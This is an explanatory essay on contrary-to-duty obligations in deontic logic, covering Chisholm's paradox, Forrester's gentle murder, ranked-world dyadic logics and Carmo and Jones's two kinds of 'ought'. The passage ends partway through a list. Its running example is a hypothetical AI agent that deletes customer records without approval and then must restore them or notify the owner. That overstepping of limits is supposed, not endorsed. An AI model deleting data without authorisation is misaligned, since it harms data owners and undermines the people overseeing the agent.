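# Contrary-to-duty obligations: what an AI agent owes after it has broken a rule

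## Duties that begin when another duty is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that takes effect when someone breaks another duty. For example, you ought to keep your promises, but if you break one, you ought to apologize. Keeping the promise is the primary duty, which applies before anything has gone wrong. Apologizing is the contrary-to-duty obligation, or secondary duty. Such duties are a standard topic in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. They are also common in law, and they matter to anyone who wants software to follow rules, because software also breaks rules.

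The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives several everyday examples, including that the guilty should confess and that a borrower who misses the due date must pay a fine. Its rationale is that most people sometimes neglect their duties, and what they do next still matters.

A violation is any failure to do what a duty requires, including doing what a prohibition forbids. *Avoiding pragmatic oddity* treats the possibility of violation as a key difference between norms and other constraints. A locked door is a constraint. A "staff only" sign expresses a norm, and people can walk past it. (A shield, which blocks an agent's forbidden actions before they happen, works like the locked door.)

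More exactly, a conditional duty to do b if a holds is contrary to a primary duty to do c exactly when a and c cannot both be true. The duty to apologize for breaking a promise qualifies because you cannot both break the promise and keep it.

### Exceptions, conflicts and ordinary conditions

Secondary duties are easy to confuse with exceptions, because both start with an "if" and both change what a person should do. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, illustrate the difference with regulations for a holiday cottage. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, so an owner by the sea who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong. The colour rule is a secondary duty, so an inland owner with a white fence has obeyed it but has still broken the ban,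 and must pay any fine the ban carries.

Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, describes the same contrast as one between exceptional and "sub-ideal" situations. In a sub-ideal situation, the primary duty still holds and someone has violated it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives an example of each kind. "If you kill, kill gently" leaves the ban on killing intact, whereas the ban on killing the dog Fido gives way when Fido is attacking a child.

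Governatori and Rotolo (2006) draw the line differently, building a proof system on the intuition that a contrary-to-duty is "a special kind of normative exception". How much they disagree with Prakken and Sergot depends on what "special" means. If an exception cancels the primary duty, the white fence is a counterexample, because the inland owner would then owe no fine. If the idea is only that a breach changes what is due next, Prakken and Sergot could presumably accept it. The system has a separate connective for reparational obligations, which suggests the second reading.

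International law distinguishes exceptions to a duty from duties that arise when one is broken. Under the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), consent and force majeure are exceptions. A state does not wrong another state that has validly consented to the act, and it usually does no wrong when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible. A state that does commit a wrong acquires new duties, and under Article 29 it must still perform the obligation it breached.

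A breach of contract remains a breach even when a duty to pay damages replaces the duty to perform, so contract law is not a counterexample. Under *Lep Air Services v Rolloswin Investments Ltd; Moschi v LEP Air Services*, a 1973 decision of the House of Lords, an injured party may choose to accept a repudiatory breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending the contract. If they do, the defaulting party's remaining primary obligations lapse, and a secondary obligation to pay damages replaces them. This replacement covers only performance still to come, and the damages are owed because the original breach still counts as one.

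In a conflict of duties, unlike a case that involves only a contrary-to-duty obligation, every option breaks a duty. If you have promised to meet two friends at the same hour in different towns, you will break a promise whatever you do. If you have made only one promise and must apologize if you break it, you can avoid any violation by keeping the promise, and the duty to apologize never arises. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) contains an abstract example of a conflict, in which, given a fact a, one rule makes b obligatory and another forbids it. Under the paper's logic, b is obligatory, but an agent that does b still violates the prohibition. The paper suggests a lesser penalty for that violation, to give the agent a reason to avoid such situations altogether.

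Many conditional duties don't depend on a breach. If you borrow a car, you must return it, but borrowing it isn't wrong. In legislation, the two kinds of duty can be hard to tell apart. Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, searched the European Union's 2024 law on AI for contrary-to-duty obligations. Article 20 contains a clear example. High-risk AI systems must conform to the law, and a provider with reason to think that its system does not conform must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it.

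Article 36 is harder to classify because the answer depends on how long the primary duty lasts. The article concerns "notified bodies", the organizations that a national authority designates to assess AI systems. If such a body no longer meets the requirements for designation, the authority must investigate. Lawniczak and Benzmüller point out that, strictly speaking, the body had to meet the requirements before its designation, and not necessarily afterwards. On that reading, a body that later falls short violates no duty, and the authority's duty to investigate is an ordinary conditional one. If the body must keep meeting the requirements after designation, the duty to investigate is secondary.

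### Kinds of secondary duty

Legal texts have the most developed accounts of what a wrongdoer owes. Most of the duties they describe are to stop, limit the damage, restore, compensate, report or apologize.

The United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, a commentary on the Commission's rule, defends treating stopping as a duty of its own, even though anyone who must not do a thing must already stop doing it. The question of stopping arises only after a breach, and what must happen then depends partly on the rules about remedies. The duty to stop also presupposes that the primary duty is still in force. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, New Zealand wanted France to return two agents to detention on the island of Hao. The tribunal rejected this because France's obligation to keep them there had a fixed term, which had expired.

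Limiting the damage means keeping the effects of a breach from spreading. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company's report of a personal data breach must cover, where appropriate, measures to mitigate the possible harm (*Article 33 notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*).

The International Law Commission's articles set an order for restoring, compensating and apologizing. The responsible state must first re-establish the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless this is materially impossible or grossly disproportionate. The duty to stop the wrongful act has no such exception for proportionality. The state must then compensate for any damage that restoration does not repair. It owes "satisfaction" for whatever neither restoration nor compensation can make good, and this may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression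 of regret or a formal apology.

A duty to report must specify more details than the other duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) divides a duty to report serious AI incidents into four elements: an addressee, a trigger, a timeframe, and a consequence if no report arrives. Many jurisdictions have no such duty, and 78 of the study's 105 records on incident reporting are confirmed absences. Even the EU's duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk sets no specific deadline, requiring only that they report "without undue delay".

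Under the GDPR, a company must notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. If the notice is late, it must include reasons for the delay, according to GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*. The duty to give reasons begins when the company misses the deadline for notification, which is itself a duty that begins with a breach, so one such duty can follow from another.

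Some duties on this list can also arise without any wrongdoing, so a duty to report or to pay does not prove that someone broke a rule. A company may have to report an accidental data breach even if it broke no rule. The International Law Commission leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must pay for material loss.

### The database agent

Consider an AI agent, meaning a program that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions itself. It manages a company's customer database under these rules:

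1. The agent must not delete customer records without approval.
2. If it deletes records without approval, it must restore them within an hour.
3. If it does not restore them within the hour, it must notify the owner.

Rule 1 is the primary duty. Rule 2 is a secondary duty to restore, and rule 3 is a secondary duty to report that applies if rule 2 is violated. Rule 3 has no timeframe, so we assume the notice is due as soon as the hour is up. There is no separate duty to stop, and none is needed, because rule 1 remains in force after it is broken, so an agent that has wrongly deleted half a table must still not delete the other half.

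The example is close to existing law. The GDPR counts the accidental destruction or loss of personal data as a breach. In an illustration from the European Commission, a cloud service loses several hard drives containing its clients' data and has to notify those clients as soon as it learns of the loss.

Computer scientists describe such an agent using five terms. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the task needs, such as which records exist, whether an approval is on file and how long ago the last deletion took place. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as deleting a record, restoring a backup or sending a message, and it leads to a new state. A trace is the resulting sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. A reward is a number the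 agent receives as it acts. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

Whether the agent has violated a rule is usually a fact about the trace. If all one knows is that some records are missing, one cannot tell, because an approved deletion leaves the same gap. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) accordingly defines compliance for whole sequences of actions. An obligation there has an activating action, a required action and a deadline, and the definitions of compliance and violation refer to what happens in the sequence. For the database agent, four traces cover the cases that matter:

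| Trace | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no unapproved deletion | complies | not triggered | not triggered |
| B: deletes, restores after 40 minutes | violates | complies | not triggered |
| C: deletes, does not restore, notifies the owner | violates | violates | complies |
| D: deletes, neither restores nor notifies | violates | violates | violates |

Secondary duties are awkward to test because a well-behaved agent stays in trace A and never reaches the states where rules 2 and 3 apply. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a high reward at a checkpoint gives the agent a duty to reach it with a probability of at least 0.7. If the agent slips north towards a playground, it acquires a new duty to get back to the start with a probability of at least 0.6 and try again. To check that this second duty held, the researchers forced the agent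 north and evaluated its obligations from there.

### Ideal worlds and the agent in breach

Logicians came to obligation by a different route. In standard deontic logic, the basic system of the field, "it ought to be that p" has the symbol Op and means that p is true in every ideal world. A world here is a complete way things could be, and an ideal world is one where everything is as it should be. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) speaks of "acceptable" worlds and includes a further condition, that there is always at least one of them. It follows that obligations never contradict each other. If p and not-p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that acceptable world, which is impossible. In symbols, with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and":

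¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

Nothing follows about the actual world. Op can be true while p is false, and that is how the logic leaves room for violations.

Let d stand for "the agent deletes records without approval" and treat each trace as a world. Rule 1 becomes O¬d: no ideal world contains such a deletion. Trace A can therefore be ideal, but B, C and D cannot. The ideal worlds contain no wrongly deleted records to restore and no failed restoration to report, so they don't help us choose between B, C and D. Standard deontic logic simply classes all three as non-ideal. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) identifies this as the problem. Fulfilling a secondary duty leads to a world that is better than the alternative but still imperfect, so the meaning of "ought" has to involve several levels of preferability. Prakken and Sergot make the same diagnosis, and four sentences that the philosopher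 Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 show that the problem can lead to outright contradiction.

One response, used in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026), is to separate two senses of "ought", one for what should ideally be the case and one for what should be the case now that a violation has occurred. An agent that has just deleted the records needs the second sense. Not all recent formal systems provide it. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), a theory of how actions bring obligations into and out of force, leaves both explicit violations and the secondary duties they trigger to future work.

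After an agent deletes records without approval, rule 1 still forbids further deletions, but it doesn't specify what the agent should do about the records that are gone. What must a rule system contain to guide an agent that has already broken a rule?

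## Chisholm's paradox and the failure of standard deontic logic

At a minimum, the system must be able to state a secondary duty alongside the primary one without contradicting itself. Standard deontic logic can't do this. Roderick Chisholm showed why in a four-page article of December 1963. Its targets, according to Ostalé García (2014), in *Sellars y los imperativos contrarios al deber*, were the logics that Georg Henrik von Wright, Arthur Prior and Alan Ross Anderson had published in the 1950s. Chisholm's example concerns a man, Jones in most retellings, whose neighbours need help:

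1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Sentence 1 states the primary duty and sentence 3 states a secondary duty. Sentence 2 is also conditional, but its condition is that Jones does the right thing, so it isn't contrary to duty. The story makes sense. If Jones is going to stay at home, he should at least not tell his neighbours that he is coming, because they may then not look for help elsewhere.

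### Two demands and a contradiction

Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, set two requirements for translating the four sentences into symbols. The translations must be consistent, since the story could be true, and none may follow from another, since each sentence adds information. For example, knowing that Jones stays at home doesn't tell us whether he should call ahead if he goes.

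Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The arrow in p → q is the material conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false. The argument relies on propositional logic and two principles of standard deontic logic, K and D. K is the principle that if O(p → q) and Op are true, so is Oq. D is the ban on contradictory obligations from the previous section, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p).

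The most natural translation keeps "ought" where the English has it, outside the conditional in sentence 2 and inside it in sentence 3. The contradiction takes four steps:

| Formula | Justification |
|---|---|
| Og | sentence 1 |
| O(g → t) | sentence 2 |
| ¬g → O¬t | sentence 3 |
| ¬g | sentence 4 |
| Ot | from Og and O(g → t), by K |
| O¬t | from ¬g and ¬g → O¬t, by propositional logic |
| Ot ∧ O¬t | from Ot and O¬t |
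| contradiction | D rules out Ot ∧ O¬t |

Translating both conditionals the same way removes the contradiction, but it violates the second requirement, because the sentences are no longer logically independent.

Suppose "ought" governs the whole conditional both times, so that sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t). Then ¬g no longer yields O¬t, but sentence 3 now follows from sentence 1. By the inheritance rule, which holds throughout standard deontic logic, Op implies Oq whenever p → q is a logical truth. If Jones goes, then "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" is automatically true, because its condition is false. So Og implies O(¬g → ¬t). By the same reasoning, Og also implies O(¬g → t), which means it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he tells them he is coming. In the case of the database agent, the ban on unapproved deletion would make both "if it deletes, it restores" and "if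 it deletes, it wipes the backups too" obligatory, so a secondary duty in this form does not distinguish repair from further damage.

Now suppose we put "ought" inside the conditional in both conditional sentences, so that sentence 2 becomes g → Ot. This follows from sentence 4, because Jones doesn't go and a material conditional with a false condition is true. Again the formula is true too easily. The sentence "if the agent deletes records, it ought to wipe the backups" would be true of any agent that has deleted nothing.

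The only other combination, g → Ot with O(¬g → ¬t), makes both conditionals redundant. That exhausts the obvious translations.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why keeping the natural translation and giving up D doesn't help, though some philosophers already reject D because they think real moral dilemmas exist. One reason is that Ot ∧ O¬t would still follow, and Jones isn't in a dilemma about what to tell the neighbours. Another is that in every logic of this family a single dilemma makes everything obligatory. Ot and O¬t combine into O(t ∧ ¬t), and every statement follows from a contradiction. The inheritance rule then makes every statement obligatory, so after one breach an agent would be obliged both to do and not to do every action.

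The puzzle doesn't depend on the details of Chisholm's story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* repeats it with an example about a residential neighbourhood, adapted from Prakken and Sergot. The example has four sentences: there ought to be no dogs; it ought to be that if there are no dogs, there are no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; and there are dogs. The same contradiction follows, although they mention no actions or order of events.

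### Factual and deontic detachment

The contradiction depends on two ways of getting from a conditional duty to an unconditional one. Write O(q|p) for "q is obligatory given p", and leave open for now how to analyse it. Factual detachment goes from the facts:

p and O(q|p), therefore Oq

Deontic detachment goes from another duty:

Op and O(q|p), therefore Oq

In Chisholm's example, factual detachment gives O¬t from the fact that Jones stays at home, and deontic detachment gives Ot from his duty to go. The example leads to a contradiction only if both principles are used.

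This also explains why uniform translations avoid the contradiction. As Ostalé García sets out, O(p → q) yields Oq when combined with Op, but not with p. The form p → Oq yields Oq when combined with p, but not with Op. Writing both conditionals in the same form therefore blocks one kind of detachment.

Loewer and Belzer point out that standard deontic logic can't allow both inferences and keep the four sentences consistent. Logicians therefore tended to split into two camps, each with a decent case.

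The case for factual detachment is practical. If an agent ought to restore any records it deletes, and it has deleted some, then it ought to restore them. Without this inference, it is hard to see what the rule is for, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that problem as the central challenge for opponents of factual detachment. Supporters can add that sentence 2 only describes what Jones should do in good circumstances, so it doesn't guide him once things have gone wrong.

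Supporters of deontic detachment reply that Jones shouldn't be able to escape one duty by planning to break another. While he can still go, he ought to go, and so he ought to call ahead, even if he won't in fact go. Deontic detachment is also how people ordinarily read a rule book. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (Saint Croix and Thomason, 2014) gives the example of employees who ought to work on weekdays that aren't holidays and ought to receive pay for every day they work. Deontic detachment lets us draw the useful conclusion that they ought to receive pay for those weekdays.

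For an agent already in breach, though, unrestricted deontic detachment can be dangerous. Suppose the database agent has one more rule: if it has deleted nothing without approval, it must certify at the end of the day that the records are intact. Since it ought to have deleted nothing without approval, it follows by deontic detachment that it ought to issue the certificate, even after it has deleted half a table without approval. A sensible company would add a rule that an agent that has made unapproved deletions must not issue the certificate. The rules and the unapproved deletion would then form an instance of Chisholm's paradox.

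Unrestricted factual detachment has the opposite fault, because it lets a breach the agent could still avoid create new duties. Many in the deontic camp therefore accept a restricted version, which applies only once the breach is in some sense settled. Time-based solutions develop this idea further.

### Gentle murder

James Forrester published a shorter paradox in 1984. You ought not to kill. If you do kill, you ought to kill gently. You kill. Let k stand for "you kill" and m for "you kill gently". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the contradiction as follows:

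| Formula | Justification |
|---|---|
| O¬k | you ought not to kill |
| k → Om | if you kill, you ought to kill gently |
| k | you kill |
| Om | from k and k → Om, by propositional logic |
| m → k | logical truth: killing gently is killing |
| Om → Ok | from m → k, by the inheritance rule |
| Ok | from Om and Om → Ok |
| contradiction | D rules out Ok ∧ O¬k |

The result is bad even before the last line, because it implies that a murderer who intends to kill gently has a duty to kill.

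Forrester's own derivation was slightly different. According to Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, it began with O(k → m) and moved to k → Om by the principle that O(p → q) implies p → Oq. Ostalé García notes that this principle isn't a theorem of standard deontic logic. If it were added, a single killing would make everything obligatory, because O¬k already implies O(k → q) for any q. The version in the table is the better argument because it doesn't need the principle.

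The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda called Forrester's example the deepest paradox of deontic logic. It is harder than Chisholm's in one respect, because fulfilling the secondary duty, to kill gently, entails violating the primary duty not to kill. In Chisholm's example, Jones can go to help his neighbours without telling them he is coming. He would break the rule about calling ahead, but he would fulfil his primary duty to help and also do what the secondary duty requires, which is not to tell them.

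Forrester's derivation also does not use deontic detachment. Someone who rejects deontic detachment to answer Chisholm's paradox must therefore give up either factual detachment or the inheritance rule to answer Forrester's.

Forrester suspected the inheritance rule, and there are independent reasons to distrust it. It implies that if you ought to post a letter, you ought to post it or burn it. Prior found in 1958, with the paradox of the Good Samaritan, that the rule also causes trouble for ordinary duties of repair. Suppose Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed. If the content of that duty is "someone has robbed Smith and Jones helps", then by inheritance it ought to be the case that someone has robbed Smith. Likewise, an agent that ought to restore the records it wrongly deleted would be obliged to have wrongly deleted them.

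Many philosophers think these cases can be solved simply by keeping the wrong out of the content of the duty. The robbery is a fact about the situation, and the duty is only to help. We can describe the database agent's duty as making the table match this morning's backup, which doesn't entail that anyone deleted anything. Gentle murder is harder to handle this way because the killing itself has to be gentle. Forrester built the example to block this kind of solution, but Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1985 that one works here too.

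Giving up inheritance altogether would also block inferences we want. The rule that lets us infer "you ought to kill" from "you ought to kill gently" also lets us infer "you ought not to kill gently" from "you ought not to kill", since whoever doesn't kill doesn't kill gently. We want the second inference. Likewise, a ban on deleting customer records without approval should cover the records of customers in Canada without a separate rule.

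Limiting factual detachment looks more promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses how odd it is that a future and entirely avoidable murder should create a duty to murder gently. The usual defense of factual detachment, which treats the primary duty as merely ideal, is also much less convincing here. It is tolerable to say that Jones ought "ideally" to have gone, but hard to accept that a man about to kill his mother is only ideally obliged not to.

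Joaquin instead rejects the way Forrester states the problem. On this view, "ought" applies to instructions such as "stop" and not to descriptions such as "Smith stops", so we can't infer a duty to kill from a duty to kill gently just because killing gently is killing. Joaquin argues partly from a counterexample to the inheritance rule, in which "If Amanda's room is dirty, Amanda cleans it" doesn't entail that if the room ought to be dirty, Amanda ought to clean it. This entailment does fail, but the rule that the paradox uses, from standard deontic logic, applies only to conditionals that are logical truths, and the one about Amanda isn't. Joaquin also surveyed earlier solutions and found no consensus on any of them.

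### Why ideal worlds cannot help

Saint Croix and Thomason think it is a mistake to look for a single solution to Chisholm's paradox. They argue that it contains several problems: how unconditional "oughts" depend on context, how to formalize conditional ones, and how to distinguish a standing rule from a judgment about a particular case. A standing rule can have exceptions. For example, "If you get a bill from the carpet cleaner, you ought to pay it" is still a good rule even though you ought not to pay when nobody has cleaned the carpet.

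The best evidence that a theory of conditionals can't fix the paradox on its own is a version with no "if" in it. Jones ought to help his neighbours, but he won't, so he ought to tell them that he isn't going to help. Standard deontic logic always combines two duties into one, so it implies that Jones ought to both help them and tell them that he won't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same fault, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity, in a case where you ought to both keep a promise and apologize for not keeping it.

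Saint Croix and Thomason explain what has gone wrong with a card game. A queen lies on the left and a two on the right, and Jones picks a side twice, with these payoffs:

| First pick | Second pick | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $500 |
| Left | Right | $0 |
| Right | Left | $250 |
| Right | Right | $350 |

Jones ought to pick left first. If he picks right instead, he ought to pick right again, because that gets him $350, the most he can still get. In the best possible game he picks left both times, but picking left after he has picked right would get him $100 less. An onlooker could still say, with regret, that Jones ought to be picking left by now. Saint Croix and Thomason hold that both claims can be true, because each assumes a different set of open possibilities. Only the possibilities still open to Jones count in deciding what he should do next.

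Standard deontic logic doesn't make that adjustment, because its obligations depend only on the ideal worlds. In all of those worlds Jones goes to his neighbours and nobody kills anyone, gently or otherwise, so they don't show what someone who breaks either rule should do. Because ¬g is false in every ideal world, O(¬g → ¬t) would be true whatever we put in place of ¬t, which is why it was an empty translation of sentence 3.

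The gap affects ordinary duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a parent may have a duty to lock the front door at night only because other people have stolen and murdered. If the ideal worlds are those in which nobody ever violates a duty, people there have no reason to lock the door.

Peter Mott's *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) concludes that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from this one, not on what happens in a perfect world. Loewer and Belzer likewise say that Arabella, who replaces Jones in their version, may have actual duties to which the ideal worlds are irrelevant, because the actual world already contains so many moral lapses.

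Nearly all deontic logicians now accept that a one-place "ought" combined with a material conditional can't express a secondary duty, but they still disagree about what should replace it. Some keep the one-place "ought" and look for a better conditional, while others treat conditional obligation, O(q|p), as a basic notion and interpret it by ranking the worlds in which p is true.

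## Conditional obligation as the best of what remains

Bengt Hansson in 1969, and David Lewis and Bas van Fraassen in the early 1970s, replaced standard deontic logic's division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal with a ranking from better to worse. On this approach, O(q|p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024), in *Dyadic Obligations*, trace the idea to the theory of rational choice, which also treats judging what to do as looking for the best available option.

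To evaluate a conditional obligation, we set aside the worlds where its condition is false and check whether q holds in all the best worlds that remain. For an unconditional obligation, written O(q|⊤), we set nothing aside, because ⊤ is any statement that is true in every world. Lennart Åqvist worked out which inferences are valid under this definition in three systems, E, F and G. System E assumes nothing about the ranking, and the other two assume progressively more.

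### Four worlds for Jones

Jones can go to his neighbours or stay at home, and in either case he can tell them he is coming or not. This gives four worlds, which we can rank as follows:

| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them he is coming? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | no |
| 4 (worst) | no | yes |

With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", all three duties in Chisholm's example are true:

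- O(g|⊤): the best world of all is world 1, and Jones goes in it.
- O(t|g): worlds 1 and 2 remain, and in the better one he tells them.
- O(¬t|¬g): worlds 3 and 4 remain, and in the better one he doesn't tell them.

Chisholm's fourth sentence, that Jones does not go, only places the actual world at rank 3 or 4, so the four sentences are consistent. They are also independent, because swapping worlds 1 and 2 makes only O(t|g) false, swapping worlds 3 and 4 makes only O(¬t|¬g) false, and moving world 3 to the top makes only O(g|⊤) false. The ranking therefore meets both of Loewer and Belzer's requirements. It is more detailed than the story needs, since nothing Chisholm wrote settles whether going unannounced is better than staying at home quietly.

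The gentle murder case needs three worlds, ranked from best to worst: no killing, a gentle killing and a brutal killing. On this ranking, you ought not to kill, and given that you kill, you ought to kill gently. Oddly, it also follows that given that you kill, you ought to kill, because the best worlds in which you kill are all worlds in which you kill. The same reasoning gives O(p|p), the obligation of p given p, for any p, and Ciabattoni and colleagues report a long debate over whether this is a reasonable law. The obligation to kill given that you kill no longer contradicts the duty not to kill, because the two obligations have different conditions.

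The database agent's traces rank from best to worst in alphabetical order. Trace A contains no unapproved deletion. If the agent has deleted records, the best trace left is B, where it restores them within the hour. If it has also failed to restore them, the best trace left is C, where it notifies the owner. One ranking therefore yields all three rules, including the one that applies after the agent breaks a secondary duty.

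### Two inferences that fail

The ranking supports deontic detachment. If p holds in all the best worlds, those worlds are also among the best p-worlds, so anything that holds in all the best p-worlds holds in them too. Jones ought to go, and he ought to tell his neighbours if he goes, so O(t|⊤) is true, meaning that he ought to tell them.

Factual detachment fails. Jones stays at home and O(¬t|¬g) is true, but O(¬t|⊤) is false because in the best world he tells his neighbours he is coming. Nothing Jones does could make it true, because the ranking is the same from the standpoint of every world in the model, so an obligation that holds in one world holds in all of them. Giving up factual detachment keeps the logic consistent, but it leaves Jones with only one unconditional duty about the phone call, which is to say that he is coming.

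We can't simply add factual detachment to the system, because that would bring back Forrester's paradox, as van der Torre and Tan (2000) point out in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*.

The ranking also has to block strengthening the antecedent, a principle that would let us add any condition we like to a duty. We could then infer from "you ought not to kill" that if you kill, you ought not to kill, which conflicts with the duty to kill gently in that case. But some strengthening is useful. Van der Torre and Tan want to infer from "Smith should not kill Jones" that Smith should not kill Jones in the morning.

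An obvious compromise is to allow a stronger condition whenever the duty can still be fulfilled under it. Van der Torre and Tan show that this isn't enough:

1. You ought not to kill.
2. So you ought not to kill gently, by the inheritance rule.
3. You can kill without killing gently, so the duty in line 2 can still be fulfilled by someone who kills.
4. So, given that you kill, you ought not to kill gently.

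Line 4 contradicts the secondary duty, even though it is derived from the primary duty alone. To prevent this, Van der Torre and Tan require that a derivation strengthen any conditions before it weakens any duties.

System G has a different restriction, which Parent and Benzmüller (2023) explain in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* as the principle that using a permission leaves your other duties unchanged. If some of the best worlds are Tuesdays, then Tuesday counts as permitted, and the ban on unapproved deletion still holds on Tuesdays. Unapproved deletion isn't permitted, so the ban does not carry over to the worlds where the agent has already deleted something without approval.

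The definition also assumes that best worlds exist. Suppose the agent must restore deleted records as soon as possible, and that any restoration could have been slightly faster. Then no world with a deletion is best. Every statement is trivially true in "all the best worlds" when there are none, so the agent would be obliged to do everything. System F rules this out by assuming that every possible condition has a best world. Lewis rejected the assumption and changed the definition, so that O(q|p) requires only that some world with p and q is better than every world with p but not q. On that version the agent ought to restore the records within the hour, even if no restoration time is best.

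Software can work with these systems. Ciabattoni and colleagues developed a method for E that either proves a formula or constructs a counterexample, and showed that checking validity in E is in the same complexity class as in ordinary propositional logic. Parent and Benzmüller encoded E and its extensions in the proof assistant Isabelle and used it to verify which assumptions about the ranking make which inferences valid.

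### Whether the conditional is enough

A defender of the ranking can reply that Jones doesn't need an unconditional duty. He knows he is staying at home, so he should do what is best given that, which is to keep quiet. O(t|⊤) is harmless because it only describes what would be best with every possibility still open. Similarly, the database agent can put its current situation into the condition and do whatever is best given that. This resembles a policy in reinforcement learning, which assigns an action to every state.

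This answer is good but incomplete, because somebody still has to choose which facts go into the condition, and the resulting duties depend on that choice. If we leave out the unapproved deletion, we get the duties of an agent that has not broken the rule, such as the duty to certify that the records are intact. If we include every true statement, whatever happens comes out obligatory. Suppose Jones stays at home but tells his neighbours he is coming. Then O(t|¬g ∧ t) is true, by the same law that made killing obligatory given killing, so he ought to tell the lie he is telling.

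The condition should presumably contain only facts that the agent can no longer change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this view to Judith Decew, who argued in 1981 that a condition must be "settled", not merely true, before we may infer an unconditional duty from it. System E can't express this distinction. Its operator for what is settled covers every world in the model, so Jones's staying at home never counts as settled as long as the model includes a world where he goes.

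### Carmo and Jones's two kinds of "ought"

José Carmo and Andrew J. I. Jones built a logic around this distinction and have published several versions since 1997. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, set out the 2013 version, which works as follows:

1. A context is a set of worlds. A function called ob assigns to each context the propositions that are obligatory in it.
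2. Each world has a set of "actual versions", the worlds still open given what the agents have decided. It also has a set of "potential versions", which includes these and any others that would have been open if the agents had decided differently.
3. A proposition is actually obligatory if ob assigns it to the set of actual versions and it is false in at least one of them. The last clause means that nobody has a duty to do what they can't fail to do.
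4. A proposition is ideally obligatory if it passes the same test for the set of potential versions.

Carmo and Jones's definition of the conditional obligation O(q|p) requires that p and q can be true together, and that ob assigns q to every context within p where q is still possible.

Both kinds of detachment then hold in a limited form. If O(q|p) is true, p is fixed, and q and not-q are both still possible, then q is actually obligatory. If p is ideally obligatory, O(q|p) is true, and p and q are potentially possible together, then "p and q" is ideally obligatory.

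Kjos-Hanssen (2016), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, first written as a student paper in 1996, models Jones's case with three worlds. In the actual world Jones stays at home and says nothing. In another he stays at home and tells his neighbours he is coming. In the third he goes and tells them. Because he has decided not to go, only the two worlds where he stays at home are actual versions, but all three are potential versions.

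In any context that includes the third world, the obligatory propositions are those true there, so ideally Jones ought to go and tell his neighbours. If we remove that world, the obligatory propositions are those true in the world where he stays at home quietly, so he actually ought not to tell his neighbours. Because the two duties involve different operators, they neither contradict each other nor combine into a duty to go without telling anyone. The breach can also be expressed in the logic, as an ideal duty that Jones does not fulfil.

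The system can also handle a breach of a secondary duty. Kjos-Hanssen considers a household that ought to have no dog, ought to put up a warning sign if it has one, and ought to put up a fence if it has a dog and no sign. While the owners can still give up the dog, their actual duty is to do so. If they can't give up the dog but can still put up a sign, they ought to put up the sign. If they can't put up a sign either, they ought to put up the fence. In all three cases, the duty to have no dog still counts as violated.

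The database agent's rules work the same way. Once the agent has deleted the records, the deletion is a fixed fact, and the agent has an actual duty to restore them. If it has not restored them after an hour, its actual duty is to notify the owner. It still has the ideal duty to delete nothing, because it could have decided differently.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections. First, "ought" doesn't seem to be ambiguous, since "you ought to keep your promise" and "you ought to apologize" appear to use the word in the same sense at different times. Second, the duties can't all guide action, because nobody can both keep a promise without apologizing and apologize for breaking it. If the actual duties guide action, someone who merely decides to break a promise loses the duty to keep it and has a duty to apologize instead, even though they could still change their mind.

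The objection about guidance is the more serious one, but it depends on treating a decision as fixed. It applies to Jones while he can still put his coat on, but not to the database agent, which has already deleted the records. Even if the agent can restore them, it cannot undo its breach by changing its mind.

### Deontic explosion

The more serious trouble is technical, and it comes from the conditions that Carmo and Jones placed on ob. In the 1997 version there were five:

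- (a) Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- (b) Whether a proposition is obligatory in a context depends only on which worlds of that context make it true.
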